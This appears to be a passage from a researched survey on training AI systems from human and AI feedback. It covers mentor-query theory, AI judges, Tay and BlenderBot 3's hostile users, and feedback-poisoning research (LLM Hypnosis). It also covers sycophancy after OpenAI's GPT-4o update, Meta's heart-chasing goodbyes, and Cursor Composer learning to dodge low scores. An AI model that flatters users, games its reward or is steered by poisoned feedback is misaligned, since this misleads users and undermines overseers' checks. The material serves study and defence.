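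Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. For any such event (within limits on how hard it is to detect), the list includes a world that matches the real one until the event happens, after which all reward stops. No observation can rule this world out before the event occurs. As long as the agent takes this world into account, it avoids the event or leaves the choice to the mentor. The chance that it causes the event by itself is at most

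(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave this imagined world at the start. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring the limit down to 1%.

The proof requires the agent's lists to include the real world and the mentor's real policy. The theorem makes an exception for actions the mentor chooses, so protection from a disaster also depends on trusting the mentor not to cause it. Unlike the overseers of the Atari games, the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to recognise danger in somebody else's plan. The results don't show how long any of this takes, and a computer could do the calculation only with a very simple list of worlds.

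*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates for how often a learner asks a mentor for help. The learner faces T situations in a row. In each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance is the product of these chances. A low average risk is not enough, because a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 situations leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

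The theory also needs an assumption about similarity, which the researchers call local generalization. If the learner reuses an answer that the mentor gave in another situation, the added risk is at most L × d, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and d is 0.05, reusing the answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of situations is in the worst case almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, although the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each unrelated to the right action in the others. The learner can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in some, and the small risks add up.

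The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. The learner keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and follows one of them. It asks the mentor for help when the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, which limits the harm from each mistake. It also asks at random, which limits the number of mistakes. Under these conditions, the gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, and so does the share of situations in which the learner asks for help.

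*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner that must also do useful work and whose actions can have permanent effects. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same point, so a learner that ruins its situation on the first day and then makes the best of it counts as a failure. Even by this standard, the learner's average shortfall per step goes to zero.

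The number of requests grows roughly as T to the power of (4n + 1)/(4n + 2) in the 2024 result and (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) in the 2025 result, where n is the number of dimensions, or separate numbers needed to describe a situation. The table gives these powers for a million steps. Because the formulas are upper limits and the table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, it shows only how strongly the guarantee depends on n.

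| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with a request, 2024 formula | Share of steps with a request, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

Under the 2025 formula, the share falls to 1% after 100 million steps if n is 1, and after about 10⁴⁴ steps if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues call the 2025 rates "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could improve the rates a great deal, because the learner would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

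Experiments with simulated control tasks are more encouraging. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect and avoid states they could not get out of, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to call for help if they got stuck. These agents needed fewer interventions than earlier methods did. However, the states were irreversible only for the agents, since a person can put the object back on the table.

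### Where a public chatbot breaks the assumptions

The similarity assumption causes the most trouble for a public chatbot. "A shop I know has charged me twice" and "A shop I don't know has charged me twice" differ by one word, but the first calls for a dispute and the second may be theft. A better measure of distance would put the two messages far apart. The theory does not require the learner to understand that measure, but the learner must be able to calculate distances with it perfectly. This is like having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe in the 2025 paper as a major open problem.

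Both of these theories assume a mentor who follows one fixed policy, but a bank has many trainers who disagree, and it changes its rules. After a rule change, the learner would keep using old answers in situations it counted as familiar, and only its random questions could reveal the mistake. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so the mentor's behavior can change over time, but the policy must still be on the agent's list.

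The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts. If the invented chatbot asked for help in 1% of its conversations, and each request took as long as a review, the requests would occupy all 50 reviewers, who would have to answer while customers waited, including at night. The theories also assume that the learner meets one situation at a time and learns from each answer before the next. A chatbot handles thousands of conversations at once, and if its weights are fixed and it has no shared memory, it will repeat the same question across conversations until the next update.

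A chatbot can't see everything that matters, such as whether the person typing is the account holder, but the 2025 theory assumes that the learner can. No one can write down a family of policies that is both simple enough to learn and certain to include the way a good trainer would handle every customer. A chatbot's users also choose every word they type, but for some families the proofs assume a limit on how precisely anyone can choose the situations the learner meets.

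Asking for help can still be a good idea despite these gaps, but the guarantee no longer holds. Even so, the random questions are worth copying because they can catch mistakes the system is confident about.

### A model of the trainer

The Blocker copied a person's decisions to stop an action. A program can also copy the scores a person gives an agent to teach it, so that training continues after the person has left. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithms and were paid $20 each. The participants guided agents in three simple video games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek, with the agent as the seeker.

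In GUIDE, participants gave feedback for ten minutes by moving the mouse over a scale, which produced a score for every step the agent took. GUIDE added this score to the game's reward. Meanwhile, a second neural network learned to predict each participant's score from what was on the screen and what the agent did. The participants then stopped, and the network supplied the scores for another ten minutes.

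Zhang and colleagues report a success rate up to 30% higher than that of GUIDE's "RL baseline", which is reinforcement learning without the human feedback. Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), an article from the university where most of the team works, says the gain was over the best existing human-guided methods, but the researchers' own paper is the better authority. The gain is notable for ten minutes of an untrained person's time, though "up to" means that this was the best result rather than the average.

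A network trained to copy a human trainer also copies that trainer's faults. GUIDE assumes that everyone's feedback has the same constant delay, so if a trainer reacts more slowly, the network learns to score the wrong moments and keeps doing so. According to the Pratt School of Engineering, participants' spatial reasoning and decision speed significantly affected how well they guided an agent. A company that copied a weaker trainer would therefore get that person's weaknesses in every later session.

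The network treats a score as depending only on the situation and the action, but in the virtual-dog experiment, people's scores also depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. A trainer might praise an agent's clumsy search in the eighth minute but criticise the same search in the eighteenth, when the agent can do better. The network stops learning in the tenth minute, so it will presumably keep giving the clumsy search high scores. It must also extrapolate scores for situations that the agent reaches only after the person has gone.

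Boyuan Chen, who leads the laboratory behind GUIDE, argues that a coach can be less skilled than the player, because judging improvement is easier than mastering the task and many coaches of champions were never champions themselves. His argument holds for coaches who keep watching and raise their standards as the player improves. GUIDE's copy of the human trainer doesn't do that, although the games' own rewards can make up for some of its errors. A chatbot usually has no second source of reward.

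### AI judges in place of trainers

For language models, the usual substitute for a human trainer is another language model that compares or scores replies, rather than a copy of one trainer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, gives cost as the main reason. It warns that bias or overconfidence in the judging model can distort what the trained model learns, as can a change in the kind of material it judges. Many systems therefore keep some human supervision.

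An AI judge can pass its errors on to another judge trained on its opinions. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compares two judges for the strategy game Freeciv, both trained on the same 3,592 pairs from recorded games. One learned from the games' outcomes, and the other from the opinions of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On ordinary pairs, the first was right 85.9% of the time and the second 76.3%. On "trap" pairs, presumably those where the worse option looks better, the figures were 61.0% and 39.1%, the latter worse than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's own errors were most common on trap pairs, where a judge most needed good labels, and only 48.9% of its labels for them were correct.

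Judges also tend to be too lenient, at least with robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs as successes, and that another judge's errors were all of this kind. A judge can also become less reliable as the system improves, even if nothing has trained the system to deceive it. In one test, a fixed judge accepted 31.1% of a certain type of failure before the robot's policy improved and 50.0% of the remaining ones afterwards. A larger share of the remaining failures happened below the rim of a tray, where the judge accepted 148 out of 160. A company that measured a judge's accuracy only once, at the start, would miss this change.

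Predicting a particular person's judgments is harder for a model than giving a general verdict. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested a model that was given some of a buyer's choices between two options and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the study concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation reliably. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users of coding agents with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent in 357 of them. The simulated user identified the exact preference behind about two-thirds of those corrections. That may be accurate enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but not for replacing a human trainer.

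Cheaper judges can also produce worse assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on scores derived from a judge with 3 billion weights did significantly worse than those trained with a 14-billion-weight judge. A company that saves money on people may therefore have to spend some of it on a better judge.

An AI judge can save a lot of attention without replacing the reviewers. Suppose a judge reads all million of the invented chatbot's daily conversations and flags 90% of the 100 faulty ones, along with 1% of the rest. The 50 reviewers would still read about 10,000 conversations a day, as many as in the 1% sample, but they would see about 90 faults instead of one. Even if the judge missed 60% of the faults, the reviewers would see about 40. But if the judge can't recognise a certain type of fault, reviewers who read only flagged conversations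 will never see it. The company would do better to give 40 reviewers the flagged conversations and have the other ten read at random. Those ten would cover 0.2% of the traffic, so they would see a fault that the judge always missed about once every five days if it occurred 100 times a day.

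## Learning from the public when some users are hostile

A company that can't afford enough trainers may want its users to teach the system instead, since they see every reply and their votes are free. But some people enjoy making a public chatbot say offensive things. Microsoft's Tay is the standard example, although Microsoft has never explained how much Tay learned from the people who abused it. Meta's BlenderBot 3 is less famous but much better documented.

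### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, writes that the company had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay before opening it to a wider public. Microsoft had also run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China since late 2014, apparently without a major incident.

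Within hours Tay was posting antisemitic and racist messages. Microsoft took it offline after less than 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Lee apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He didn't say what the vulnerability was.

Microsoft's other statements are no more specific. In its first, reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), the company linked the bad replies to the fact that Tay was still learning. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The company has never published how Tay learned, how soon a conversation could affect its replies to other people, or whether anyone reviewed what it learned.

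One well-established cause of Tay's offensive posts was its "repeat after me" command, which made it post whatever the user typed next. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger's analysis, argues that the command explains nearly all the offensive posts and that nobody taught Tay anything. The blogger cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who traced the command to rules in an open-source chatbot library and concluded that Microsoft had neglected to remove them. If he was right, the command would have worked the same way on a bot that never learned.

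The blogger overstates the case, however. He says he looked at tens of thousands of posts, but he published only a small sample that he had not chosen at random. He also claims that the news site The Verge came to the same conclusion, but its report, which Zeus News links to, says that many of the nastiest posts were copies and some of the weirder ones came unprompted. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

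Tay may have picked up such replies from hostile users that day. Walker (2016) quotes one of its developers saying that it got smarter the more people talked to it. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Microsoft had built Tay's language abilities from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. In another example it gives, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied, "It was made up". Public data could easily have contained that sentence before the launch.

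Later accounts often omit this uncertainty. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, states that users poisoned Tay's training data. Its only source is Microsoft's post, which does not describe that mechanism. Tay shows that hostile users will exploit a public chatbot within hours, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a system learns from them.

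### What a moderator could have stopped

Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute. If a moderator needed ten seconds to approve each one, Microsoft would have needed about 17 moderators at work at any time, which it could have afforded for a launch. They would have stopped nearly all the posts that users dictated through the repeat command, because these were obviously offensive. One alert person with the authority to switch off that command could have done almost as much. Microsoft instead began deleting the worst tweets, but Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) says this was not enough. By then people had seen them, and the command still worked.

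Unprompted replies are harder to catch. "It was made up" is harmless as an answer to most questions, so a moderator would have had to read the user's tweet as well. Microsoft had prepared safe answers for some sensitive topics, including Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but such a list covers only topics that somebody thought of in advance.

If Tay was also learning from abusive conversations, a moderator would have had to keep them out of the training data as well, or restore a checkpoint from before the attack. Whether anyone could have done this in time depends on details that Microsoft has not published.

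Control over releases mattered too. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second until Microsoft took it offline again.

### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022, for adults in the United States who agreed to let it publish their conversations for research. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in its subtitle as an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, the model is trained in large batches rather than updated online. A hostile user could therefore spoil one conversation without changing the next person's.

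The website also had defences against bad messages. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked the user's messages and the bot's planned replies. If a message or planned reply looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They report that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations, in which people tested the bot's limits or sent it abuse. This figure depends on the threshold for calling a conversation adversarial. The researchers counted a conversation if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which gave 26% of conversations. A threshold of 2% raises that share to 42%, and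 1% raises it to 47%. The average conversation had 23 messages, so at the 1% threshold a single flagged message was nearly always enough.

The amount of hostility also depends on who uses the bot. Before the launch, Meta tested it with people who came through a small advertising campaign, and they were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A test with a friendly group can therefore mislead a developer about how the public will behave, which may also have happened with Tay.

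About 31% of users gave feedback at least once, and 19% of conversations contained feedback. About 95% of the bot's messages received none. Almost exactly the same proportion of Cobot's actions had received no response 22 years earlier.

The researchers checked the quality of this feedback by asking paid raters to judge samples of the same messages. Three raters judged each message, and the majority decided.

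| Users' reaction to the bot's message | Share that paid raters judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% |

Raters thus saw nothing wrong with 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Hostile users explain little of this, since the share was 44.0% in standard conversations and 50.0% in adversarial ones. Hostile users also voted less often than others, so most of them seem to have abused the bot in conversation without trying to mislead it through the buttons. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as inappropriate, and the user may sometimes have been right, for example when a message touched on something painful that an outside rater couldn't know about.

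How reliable the public looks also seems to depend heavily on how a developer counts the raters' votes. In an earlier and smaller comparison, Shuster and colleagues treated a message as bad if any one of three raters disliked it. Raters then agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Under the later majority rule, they agreed with about 51% of dislikes and 90% of likes. The two samples also came from different periods, so the change of rule may not explain the whole difference.

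Users' messages were worse than the bot's, so a chatbot that learned by imitating users would have learned mostly from messages worse than its own. Raters judged 66.3% of users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the bot's. In adversarial conversations, they found 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's.

### Deciding which users to believe

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to filter out bad feedback automatically. It divides users into helpers, who label messages correctly, and trolls, who don't. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, trains a small classifier to tell safe messages from harmful ones, using 200 labelled examples from simulated users, who each supply about ten. In most tests half the users are trolls, and an ordinary troll reverses 80% of the labels, so about 40% of all the labels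 are wrong.

The filters rely on cross-validation. The program splits the examples into groups, trains a model on all the groups but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the group it left out. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspect. One filter removes every suspect label, and another removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. A combined filter first removes the worst users and then the suspect labels of those who remain.

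A softer version gives each example a score that depends partly on the user's other examples:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the model gives the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the example itself counts. The program removes examples whose score falls below a threshold.

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit the message "You must be fun at parties" and label it safe. The model gives a 60% chance that it is harmful, so f is 0.4 for both. Ana's other labels have mostly matched the model's predictions and average 0.9, while Ben's average 0.3. With α at 0.5, the scores are:

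Ana: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

Ben: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35

If the threshold is 0.5, the program keeps Ana's label and discards Ben's. A filter based only on the message would have discarded both, and the model could not have learned from Ana's label that it was too suspicious of sarcasm.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. Errors on safe and harmful messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the error rate with a perfect filter, one that identifies exactly which data are bad.

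| Who joins the helpers | No filter | Filter on labels | Filter on users and labels | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Trolls who also choose difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Trolls who label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Trolls who label everything harmful | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
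| Lazy users who label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Trolls who submit only subtle harmful messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter removes much of the damage from most kinds of troll and does little harm when everyone is honest. With ordinary trolls, it removed 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. The rest either came from people who were trying to help or were correct.

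The filters made results worse when trolls submitted only subtle harmful messages and labelled them all safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the data then contain no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so a model trained on the same data can't tell that the labels are wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter that removes whole users removed 63% of these trolls' examples and nobody else's, yet the error rate still rose to 38%. The training sets were tiny, so small differences in the table deserve little weight, but the failure appeared with nearly every filter.

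This case is fairly realistic, because people who chat with a bot don't label their own messages. If a developer treats every message as acceptable unless somebody has flagged it, any abusive message that nobody flags enters the data marked as safe. Ju and colleagues tested their approach on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, but they scored the messages with a safety classifier trained on separate, trusted data. Considering each user's other messages then helped to find the bad ones. Some judgement from outside the crowd seems necessary when its members may be misleading.

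A patient troll could also defeat the scoring rule by earning trust first. If Ben had behaved as well as Ana until now, a false label with an f of only 0.2 would score 0.55 and get through. On a real website, he could open a new account whenever his score fell. The simulated trolls didn't adapt to the filter in either way. Ju and colleagues mention, but did not test, having trusted users police the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism. Moderators could do this, concentrating on users whose scores are near the threshold.

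### Retraining on the filtered conversations

Meta then used the public's conversations to train an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. The 2023 paper shows how much of the judgement came from paid raters.

The researchers first built a reward model. When trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, it predicted the raters' verdicts correctly 80.7% of the time. Removing reactions from users who disagreed with the model too often raised this to 82.0%. Training it instead on about 23,000 messages that raters had judged gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions raised this only slightly, to 89.2%. A model trained on fewer than 2,000 rated messages outperformed one trained on about 80,000 reactions from the public.

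The comparison favours the raters because raters also supplied the right answers for the test, so a user who sincerely wanted something different counted as wrong. Even so, the paid work was modest for what it achieved. With three raters per message, it came to about 69,000 judgements, or roughly 570 hours if each took half a minute.

In trials with a small version of the model, adding users' own messages as examples to imitate reduced the share of replies that the reward model rated as good from about 83% to 79%. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings gave 85.1%. The share rose to 90.4% when the reward model relabelled all the bot's logged replies and training encouraged the good ones and discouraged the bad ones. This last result is partly circular because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the new replies, but those replies also shared slightly more words with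 answers that Meta's researchers had written.

The training that improved the small model's replies also made them less safe in the most hostile conversations, where the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid raised the share barely above the original 64.2% and made many answers incoherent, perhaps because the model had learned what not to say but not what to say instead. The researchers then gave it a stock reply that changed the subject, and it began to overuse that reply even in harmless conversations. People at Meta had to work out a better approach from the conversations users supplied. The version that worked used varied replies that named the sensitive topic, together with examples of harmless conversations where such a reply would be wrong. It was safe 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations and kept the 90.4%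 score for quality.

For the full model, the researchers labelled the logged replies with the reward model and an updated safety classifier. They ignored approved replies if the user had sent unsafe messages. After training, the model wrote new replies to the same kind of logged conversation, the reward model and classifier labelled these, and training continued for three rounds. Before the second round, people noticed that the reward model was not catching repeated phrases or poor punctuation, so they added rules for both.

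Raters then compared the models on 213 conversations not used to train the reward model. They judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's, so bad replies fell by more than half. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. But the sample contained only conversations the researchers had deemed safe, so it doesn't show how the full model handled hostile users. The raters also did the same task as the people whose judgements had trained the reward model.

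The public's reaction, measured in 957 conversations, supports the result more weakly. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12% before, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%. But they called slightly more of its messages nonsensical, whereas the raters had called fewer so.

The updated safety classifier scored 98 out of 100 on messages from the deployment, up from 51 for the old one. The 51 understates the old classifier's general ability, because that classifier had been screening the website and any unsafe message that got through was one it had missed. Xu and colleagues write that the update did not affect performance on public test sets, but on one set of deliberately difficult messages the score fell from 86 to 79.

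BlenderBot 3x is good evidence that a developer can learn something useful from a partly hostile public if it pays people to judge a sample, but not that a system can do this continuously. All three rounds of training drew on one frozen set of public data, so trolls had no chance to respond to the new model between rounds. In continuous learning, each update would change what users do, including what attackers try, and the system would learn from that behavior in the next update. Ju and colleagues say they did not study whether errors would compound or correct themselves over such a cycle.

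### False lessons from polite users

Trolls like those who targeted Tay are fairly easy to recognise because they are abusive. Research on newer language models suggests that users who behave normally can do more lasting damage.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user could use only prompts and votes to change how a model behaved for everyone. The researchers got models to accept invented facts, prefer insecure ways of writing code, and produce plausible but false financial news. In these experiments, training on preferences changed what the model treated as true, though developers often think of it as a way to adjust tone and manners.

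How well this would work on a commercial chatbot depends on how many honest votes would dilute the false ones and on filters that companies seldom describe. But the defences from BlenderBot 3 would not help much, because a false report about a company's profits contains no abuse for a safety classifier to find, and the user's other votes may be sensible. A moderator would have to check the facts, which takes much longer than recognising an insult.

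In the bank example, a group of thieves with stolen cards might claim to know the shop, then give a thumbs-up whenever the agent believed them and left the card active. Each conversation would look like one with a satisfied customer who had been charged twice. A trainer could find the pattern only by comparing the votes with what later happened to the accounts.

Some users give harmful feedback without intending to mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the answer. A filter for dishonest labels would miss this praise because it was sincere, yet training on it would encourage the harmful behaviour. In one of the study's two chat collections, both praise and complaints tended to follow vague requests, which makes it harder to know what users were reacting to. Well-meant approval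 can also teach a model to flatter people, even when their requests are harmless.

Replacing public feedback with an AI judge's scores excludes hostile users but loses information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared replies that a model wrote with and without the user's feedback. The feedback helped the model fix the problem the user had raised, yet a judging model tended to prefer the replies written without it. A judge that has not seen the complaint may not detect the problem.

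Developers can limit the harm from a single user by keeping what the system learns from each person separate, as Cobot's builders did. For lessons meant for everyone, a thumbs-down is more useful as a reason to read the conversation than as a training signal. Raters judged about half the BlenderBot 3 messages that users disliked to be bad, compared with roughly one in six of those that drew no reaction. Trainers who started with the disliked messages would find about three times as many mistakes in the same time as they would in messages without reactions, and a malicious vote would waste a minute of their time instead of changing the model.

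## When the system learns to win approval

Even an honest thumbs-up shows only that a reply pleased somebody, and training on it makes similar replies more common, whether or not the reply helped that person. In the bank example, a worried customer may gratefully give a thumbs-up when the agent cancels her card at once, then find the next day that she can't pay for petrol, so her vote rewarded the wrong action. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a system's habit of telling people what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. It is a kind of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

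### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case happened at OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week. Over a year, the company released five major updates to its model GPT-4o, aimed mostly at personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it made them. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each practice reply on whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written principles, and whether users liked it.

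For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it, because its influence also depends on its share of the total score. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for the rest, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8.

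The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model before release. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had to choose between the users' approval and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

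The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

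*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post says that user ratings probably amplified the problem and that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither post gives measurements, and OpenAI describes its analysis as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings and how much from the other adjustments.

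The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI's trials count thumbs ratings, among other things, and a test that measures approval will favour a model trained to win it. The testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI did not give them enough weight to stop the release. It has since promised to let such judgements block a release even when the numbers look good, and to test for sycophancy.

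### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large one in a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

r is the reply's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the values are scaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

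Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5, so it agrees 27% of the time. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times over, and the raters' mild preference leads the model to agree almost two-thirds of the time.

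The effect is smaller when the model rarely agreed with the false belief to begin with. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the harder training would raise that to about 7%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that the size of this bias predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would drift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level.

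Meta has measured a similar effect with real users. Its Meta AI chatbot lets people put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million messages from the public.

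| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The highest weight produced about 28 more hearts and about 2,100 more goodbyes per 100,000 messages.

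Hearts were a poor guide in other ways too. Users seldom gave them to refusals, even when refusing was right, and the reward model was bad at telling true answers from false ones. As a practical remedy, Han and colleagues tried several weights and used a lower one. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, although the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled. The data are consistent with a gain in hearts at that weight of anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

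### Cursor's live training

OpenAI and Meta trained each version before releasing it, while Cursor updates its models from live use several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

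0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. The speed also helps training, which works best on the current model's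 behaviour. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. The company was reporting on its own product and did not publish the number of users or a margin of error. Still, whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who finds a fault an hour later will usually remove the edit.

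Live training also taught Composer two ways to avoid low scores. To open a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, a request in a format that the software can read. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Suppose that a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and that the chance of success is p. A genuine attempt then earns on average:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

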